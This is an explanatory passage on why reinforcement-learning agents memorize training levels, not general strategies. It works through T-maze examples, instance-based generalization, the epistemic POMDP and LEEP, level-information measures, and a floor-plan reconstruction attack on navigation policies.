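Dropout, ensembles and level replay all add something to the basic objective of reinforcement learning, which is to maximize the average return on the training levels. On its own, that objective does not favour a policy that works on new levels, and in some environments it favours one that fails on them.

### When two policies tie

With N training levels, training maximizes

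J(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ G(π, i)

where G(π, i) is again the average return on level i. This return is a sum over states,

G(π, i) = Σₛ dᵢ(s) Σₐ π(a | s) rᵢ(s, a)

where dᵢ(s) is how often, on average, the agent visits state s during an episode on level i, and rᵢ(s, a) is the average reward for action a there. If the agent never visits s in any training level, dᵢ(s) is always zero and the action it would take in s makes no difference to J. The network still produces some action for s, because it uses the same weights for every state, but a bad action there costs nothing in training.

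In the fully visible mazes of Zhang and colleagues, with ordinary rewards, a general policy and a lookup table of ten known routes both earn 2.1 on the ten training levels. Because their training reward is equal, which one the agent learns depends on other things, such as the inductive bias of the network. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict how an agent will behave in new environments from how it was trained, using more than 100 training pipelines and over 250 new environments for each.

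### When recognizing the level pays

A tie requires one general policy that is best on every training level. If there is none, an agent can raise its training return by recognizing the level. The possible gain is

Δ = (1/N) Σᵢ max G(π, i) − max (1/N) Σᵢ G(π, i)

The first maximum allows a different policy for each level, while the second requires the same policy for every level, without level-specific information. Δ is never negative. It is zero in the ordinary BASIC mazes and about 2 when the signs of the rewards are random, because an agent that knows each level can then earn 2.1, while one that does not can average about 0.1.

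A hidden goal has the same effect. In an invented example, an agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze with a stem two steps long and arms of three steps each. The goal is at the end of one arm, and the agent sees it only on arrival. Reaching it gives 1 point and ends the episode, each step subtracts 0.05, and the limit is 20 steps. Every training level has its own wall colour, and the goal is on the left in half of the levels.

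An agent that remembers which arm goes with which colour needs five steps, for a return of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. On a new level it has to guess. If it guesses wrong and stays in the empty arm, it earns −1.00, so its average return on new levels is (0.75 − 1.00)/2 = −0.125. An agent that ignores the colour and searches both arms needs five steps half of the time and 11 steps otherwise, so it averages (0.75 + 0.45)/2 = 0.60 on both training and new levels.

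| Policy | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the remembered arm and stays there | 0.75 | −0.125 |
| Goes to the remembered arm, but tries the other if it is empty | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Ignores the colour and searches both arms | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In training, an agent earns 0.15 more per episode by remembering than by searching. The two policies that remember earn the same return in training, although their returns differ by 0.725 on new levels. Once an agent knows all its training levels, it never enters an empty arm, so what it would do there has no effect on its return. Early in training it did enter empty arms and may have learned to turn back, but it may not do so when the walls have an unfamiliar colour.

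Garcin and colleagues describe a similar case in a gridworld where the agent sees only neighbouring cells and can follow blue tiles to the goal. One training level also has a shortcut. An agent that recognizes this level from its first view reaches the goal sooner by ignoring the tiles. In a new level that starts with the same view, the agent is likely to take the same path and miss the goal.

### Levels as fixed instances

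Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give a general proof that a finite set of levels can reward the wrong policy. They treat each training level as an instance, a fixed function from any sequence of actions to the states, observations and rewards that follow. The generator settles chance events, such as which way an enemy moves, when it creates the instance, so the same actions in that instance always have the same result. The proof assumes that the instances are sampled independently from one source and that the agent plays them equally often.

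In the underlying environment, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, but in a finite set of instances they can depend on the whole history of the episode, because that history helps to identify the instance. The difference disappears when averaged over all the training sets the generator could have produced. But an agent trains on only one set, and if that set is small, its dynamics can differ considerably from those of the underlying environment, however the agent explores.

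In the T-maze, the effect of adding levels depends on the colours. If the generator has only ten wall colours, 1,000 levels include about 100 of each. By chance, one side will have the goal in about 54 of those 100. An agent that tries this side first earns 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.54 ≈ 0.61, barely more than the 0.60 it would earn by ignoring the colour. If every level has its own colour, the advantage of memorizing the goal's side remains 0.15 however many levels there are, although the network has to store more of them.

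Bertran and colleagues prove that a policy based only on the agent's estimate of the current state can be suboptimal on the training levels, and that the best policy for the training levels can be suboptimal across all levels. They also prove that a fixed policy's return on the training levels is an unbiased estimate of its return on all levels. However, training selects a policy for its return on the training levels, so the estimate is too high for the selected policy.

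In one of their examples, an agent repeatedly chooses among several levers. Suppose there are five, and the first pays 1 point with probability 0.6 while each of the others pays 1 point with probability 0.3. The best general policy always pulls the first lever and earns 0.6 per pull on average. In a single instance, the result of every pull is fixed in advance, and the probability that at least one lever pays at a given step is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.90. An agent that has memorized the instance can therefore earn about 0.90 per pull. If it chose at random among the paying levers, the same sequence of pulls would earn only about 0.41 per pull on average in a new instance.

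Recognition helps here because the rewards are partly random. In a maze where nothing is hidden or random, the current state determines the results of every action, so the general policy can do as well as any other. Bertran and colleagues accept that seeing the full state reduces the problem they describe. Their proof therefore applies more directly to mazes with a limited view than to the fully visible mazes of Zhang and colleagues, where the better explanation is that general and memorizing policies can earn the same training reward.

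Their experiments used 500 levels of CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10 points. They also trained an agent on an unlimited supply of levels to approximate the general policy.

| Agent | Return on the 500 levels | Return on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.74 | 7.47 |
| Penalty on large weights | 9.56 | 7.49 |
| Penalty and Cutout | 9.36 | 7.99 |
| Ensemble with a shared policy | 9.54 | 8.23 |
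| Trained on unlimited levels | 9.14 | 9.05 |

The agent trained on unlimited levels generalized best but had the lowest return on the 500 levels, as the theory predicts. On levels that both agents solved, it took longer than the baseline, by an average of 4.65 frames on the 500 levels and 1.51 on new ones, in episodes of about 45 to 50 frames. Bertran and colleagues compare the baseline to a speedrunner, who finishes a known level as fast as possible by remembering every hazard. With their discount factor of 0.99, reaching the coin 4.65 frames earlier increases the discounted reward by about 5%. However, the agent with unlimited levels had hardly trained on these 500, which may explain part of its lower return.

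Their remedy was the ensemble in the table. They divided the training levels among ten policies that shared most of one network, and let the average of the ten policies act in every level. A risky jump that is safe in only one level has little chance of being chosen, because nine of the ten policies have not trained on that level. The ensemble did worse on new levels when each policy collected its own experience, so much of the benefit came from having the average policy act during training.

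### Uncertainty that is missing from training

Bertran and colleagues explain why training can favour recognizing levels. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, ask what an agent trained on a limited set of levels should do instead. In their example, a robot must find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos correctly, so training favours the map. But if it misreads more than 5% of the maps in new zoos, looking through the windows works better there.

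The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the task is fully observed. But the robot has seen too few maps to determine reliably how to read a new one, so the location of the otters is effectively partly hidden from it.

Ghosh and colleagues make this precise with Bayesian probability. Let D be what the agent could observe in its training levels, and M a candidate for the whole environment, including the levels it has not played. P(M | D) is the probability of each candidate given D. They define a new decision problem, the epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). Each episode begins with a candidate drawn from P(M | D), and the agent is not told which one it is in. The average return of a policy in this problem is

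E[ J_M(π) ], with M drawn from P(M | D)

where J_M(π) is the policy's return in M. They prove that this equals its expected return at test time, provided that the initial probabilities, before any training, correctly describe how environments arise. This is a strong assumption, since nobody can write down such probabilities for a real network and a realistic set of mazes.

The best policy in this problem usually depends on what has already happened in the episode, because a failed attempt is evidence about which candidate is the true one. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with pictures of clothing. The agent guesses the label of a picture, loses 1 point for each wrong guess, and continues until it is right or has made 20 guesses. They trained a DQN on 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label for all 20 guesses. An agent that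 tried its next most likely label after each wrong guess did better on these pictures, although both performed equally well in training.

Suppose an agent is 90% sure of one label and gives the remaining 10% to another. Repeating its first choice costs 0.1 × 20 = 2 points on average, while trying the second label after a mistake costs only 0.1. If the agent has no memory of its earlier guesses, its best policy is to choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its confidence. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in the ratio 3 to 1, so it should choose the first label 75% of the time. Without a time limit, this costs

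0.9 × (0.25/0.75) + 0.1 × (0.75/0.25) = 0.6

points on average. During training none of this matters, because an agent that has learned all its pictures never makes a wrong guess.

Finding the best action for each candidate environment and combining them is also not enough. Suppose two candidates are equally likely. One action earns 1 in the first and −2 in the second, another does the reverse, and waiting always earns 0. Waiting is not the best action in either candidate, but it is best for an agent that does not know which one it is in. Looking through the windows of the zoo is similar, since a robot that could read every map would never do it.

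### Why noise within a known level does not help

Random starts and sticky actions make training less predictable, but they create uncertainty about what happens within a level. The uncertainty that matters on a new level is about the level itself. By Bayes' rule, an agent with view o should believe that it is in level i with probability

P(i | o) = P(o | i) P(i) / Σⱼ P(o | j) P(j)

where P(o | i) is the probability of that view in level i. If the view includes a wall colour or an arrangement of objects that occurs in only one training level, P(o | j) is zero for every other level and P(i | o) is 1. Noise can change how often the agent gets each view of level i, but this probability stays at 1 as long as the identifying detail remains visible. The agent can still act on a memory of the level, which is why the noise in the mazes did so little to prevent memorization.

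Noise can even make such a memory more valuable. Suppose each move in the T-maze fails with probability 0.25, leaving the agent where it is. Each successful step then takes 4/3 attempts on average. Ignoring the few episodes that run out of time, remembering the arm earns 1 − 0.05 × 6.67 ≈ 0.67 and searching earns 1 − 0.05 × 10.67 ≈ 0.47. The advantage of remembering grows from 0.15 to 0.20 because noise adds more failed moves to a longer route.

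Noise that hides the level's identity works differently. Suppose the walls sometimes have a misleading colour, so that the remembered arm is correct only with probability r. An agent that stays in the remembered arm earns 0.75r − (1 − r), and one that turns back when it is empty earns 0.75r + 0.45(1 − r). The difference is

1.45(1 − r)

This is zero when r is 1, so the two policies that remember tie. When r is 0.9, turning back is worth 0.145 more per episode, so the agent has a reason to learn it in training. Cutout, which blanks out patches of the picture, may have helped in CoinRun partly because it sometimes hides such identifying details.

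Ghosh and colleagues prove a related result about random actions. Suppose the goal lies behind ten left-or-right choices, and the correct path is all left or all right, with equal probability. The agent returns to the start after each failure and cannot remember its earlier attempts. Its best policy is to toss a coin at the first choice and then keep to the same side, which succeeds in half of its attempts. If it has at least a 10% chance of switching sides at each later choice, it succeeds in at most 0.5 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 19%. A deterministic policy never succeeds in one of the two cases. The agent needs randomness only where it is uncertain, but an entropy bonus encourages it everywhere. However, Ghosh and colleagues also show that an entropy bonus leads to the best memoryless policy in certain problems where the agent must find an unknown goal.

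Their own remedy, LEEP, tries to produce uncertainty about the levels. It trains four policies, each on a random sample of the training levels drawn with replacement. A sample of 200 from 200 levels leaves out about 37% of them, so many levels are new to at least one policy. A penalty discourages each policy from departing too far from a combined policy,

π(a | s) = maxᵢ πᵢ(a | s) / Σ over a′ of maxᵢ πᵢ(a′ | s)

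which takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action. If three policies are certain that the agent should go left and one is certain that it should go right, the combined policy chooses each direction half of the time. A plain average would choose right only a quarter of the time.

Ghosh and colleagues compared LEEP with PPO on four ProcGen games, with 200 training levels and five runs each. LEEP had higher returns on new levels in maze, heist and dodgeball, similar returns in bigfish, and a smaller generalization gap in all four. With only 50 levels of maze, PPO's return on new levels fell during training to below that of the random policy it started from, while LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so the benefit did not come only from having several policies. These comparisons support the method more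 than the theory behind it, because four policies are a very crude approximation to all the environments that fit the training levels.

Acting well under uncertainty also means giving up some reward. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which applies the same theory to agents that learn from a fixed record of experience, points out that exploring at test time reduces reward. In the T-maze, an agent that has to search for the goal earns 0.15 less than one that already knows where it is.

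### How much a network records about its levels

Both theories concern what an agent knows about its training levels, so several researchers have tried to measure this. The usual quantity is mutual information,

I(Z; L) = H(L) − H(L | Z)

where L is the level, Z is the activity in some layer of the network, and H measures uncertainty. It is zero if the activity reveals nothing about the level.

Garcin and colleagues used their level classifier to estimate how well agents recognised levels. Its accuracy varied greatly between ProcGen games, from 92.0% in miner to 65.5% in maze and 11.6% in leaper, where the agent has to cross lanes of moving traffic. Level replay lowered the average accuracy across games but not the accuracy in maze, which was 69.7% with replay, so the evidence that replay reduces recognition comes from other games.

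If a classifier fails to identify a level, the information may still be present, because a more powerful classifier might find it. Even when a classifier succeeds, the agent may not use the information to choose its actions.

The theoretical link between this measure and the generalization gap is also weaker than it appears. The bound that Bertran and colleagues proved contains the information that the learned policy holds about the entire set of training levels. Garcin and colleagues replaced this with the information about which level the agent is currently in, which is a much smaller quantity. The T-maze shows that the bound can then fail. With 10,000 levels, each with its own colour, the second quantity is at most ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2. Returns range from −1.00 to 0.75, so the gap would have to be below

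1.75 × √(2 × 9.2 / 10,000) ≈ 0.08

But an agent that has memorized all the arms and stays in the wrong one on a new level has a gap of 0.875. The original bound still holds, because such a policy stores at least about one bit per level, but the resulting limit is larger than the whole range of returns. Low limits calculated from level recognition, such as 0.04 times the range of returns for 10,000 levels, therefore do not guarantee a small gap. The correlation that Garcin and colleagues measured between level information and the gap does not depend on the bound and is better evidence of a connection.

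Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that when the actor and critic had separate networks, the actor's contained 20% less information about the level than a shared network did, and the critic's contained 35% more. This makes sense because the value of a state depends on everything ahead in that level, while the right action often does not. Separate networks also performed better than a shared one with four times as many weights.

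The same work shows that even an ideal agent can reveal something about its level. Suppose an agent on an assembly line rejects defective parts, and its network records only whether the current part is good or bad. If 10% of the parts are defective in one level and 30% in another, a bad part makes the second level more likely. When the two levels are equally common, the network's record carries an average of about 0.05 bits of information about the level. A small amount of level information is therefore not a sign of memorization, and there is no general threshold above which level information must indicate memorization.

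### Recovering a floor plan from a policy

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, looked for stored information in an agent's actions because a navigation robot might compromise privacy by revealing a building's layout. They trained each agent on one seven-by-seven gridworld with a fixed goal. The agent received only its distance from the nearest obstacle in each of eight directions. An attacker who could query the policy, but not inspect the network, then tried to reconstruct the walls.

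The attack uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with random floor plans, works out the best policy for each, and scores each plan by how closely that policy agrees with the agent's. It keeps the highest-scoring plans, combines pairs of them, randomly alters the results, and repeats. The attacker knows the rewards and some rules about the plans, for instance that walls are one cell thick and that all free cells are connected.

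| Method | DQN: cells recovered | Policy gradient: cells recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 61.31% | 68.55% |
| Search by reinforcement learning | 81.63% | 71.42% |
| Genetic algorithm | 89.55% | 95.83% |

Each floor plan has 49 cells, so the best result is about two errors per plan. The attacker learned more from the policy-gradient agents because it could compare the probabilities of all their actions, whereas with a DQN it could see only the highest-ranked action.

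This is strong evidence that a policy can contain most of a floor plan, but these agents could find short routes only by storing something about the building, because the eight distances they observed do not show where the goal is or what lies around the corner. The results do not show that an agent with a picture of the whole maze would do the same. Several floor plans can also lead to the same policy, and the attacker then cannot tell them apart. Pan and colleagues expect the attack to be almost useless against an agent that has learned to plan in any building. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gomrokchi, Amin and Aboutalebi, 2021) studies a related attack, which tries to determine whether particular experience was in an agent's training data. The attack's success depended significantly on the agent's stage of learning.

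To find out whether an agent relies on what it has memorized, a researcher has to change the level and observe the effect. In the T-maze, one could repaint a training level in the colour of another whose goal is in the opposite arm, and an agent that relies on recognition would go to the wrong side. Pan and colleagues did something similar with a DQN that saw its gridworld from above. After they removed all the obstacles inside the map, the agent still took its old route around where the obstacles had been. They present this as a single motivating example and do not report how often it happens.
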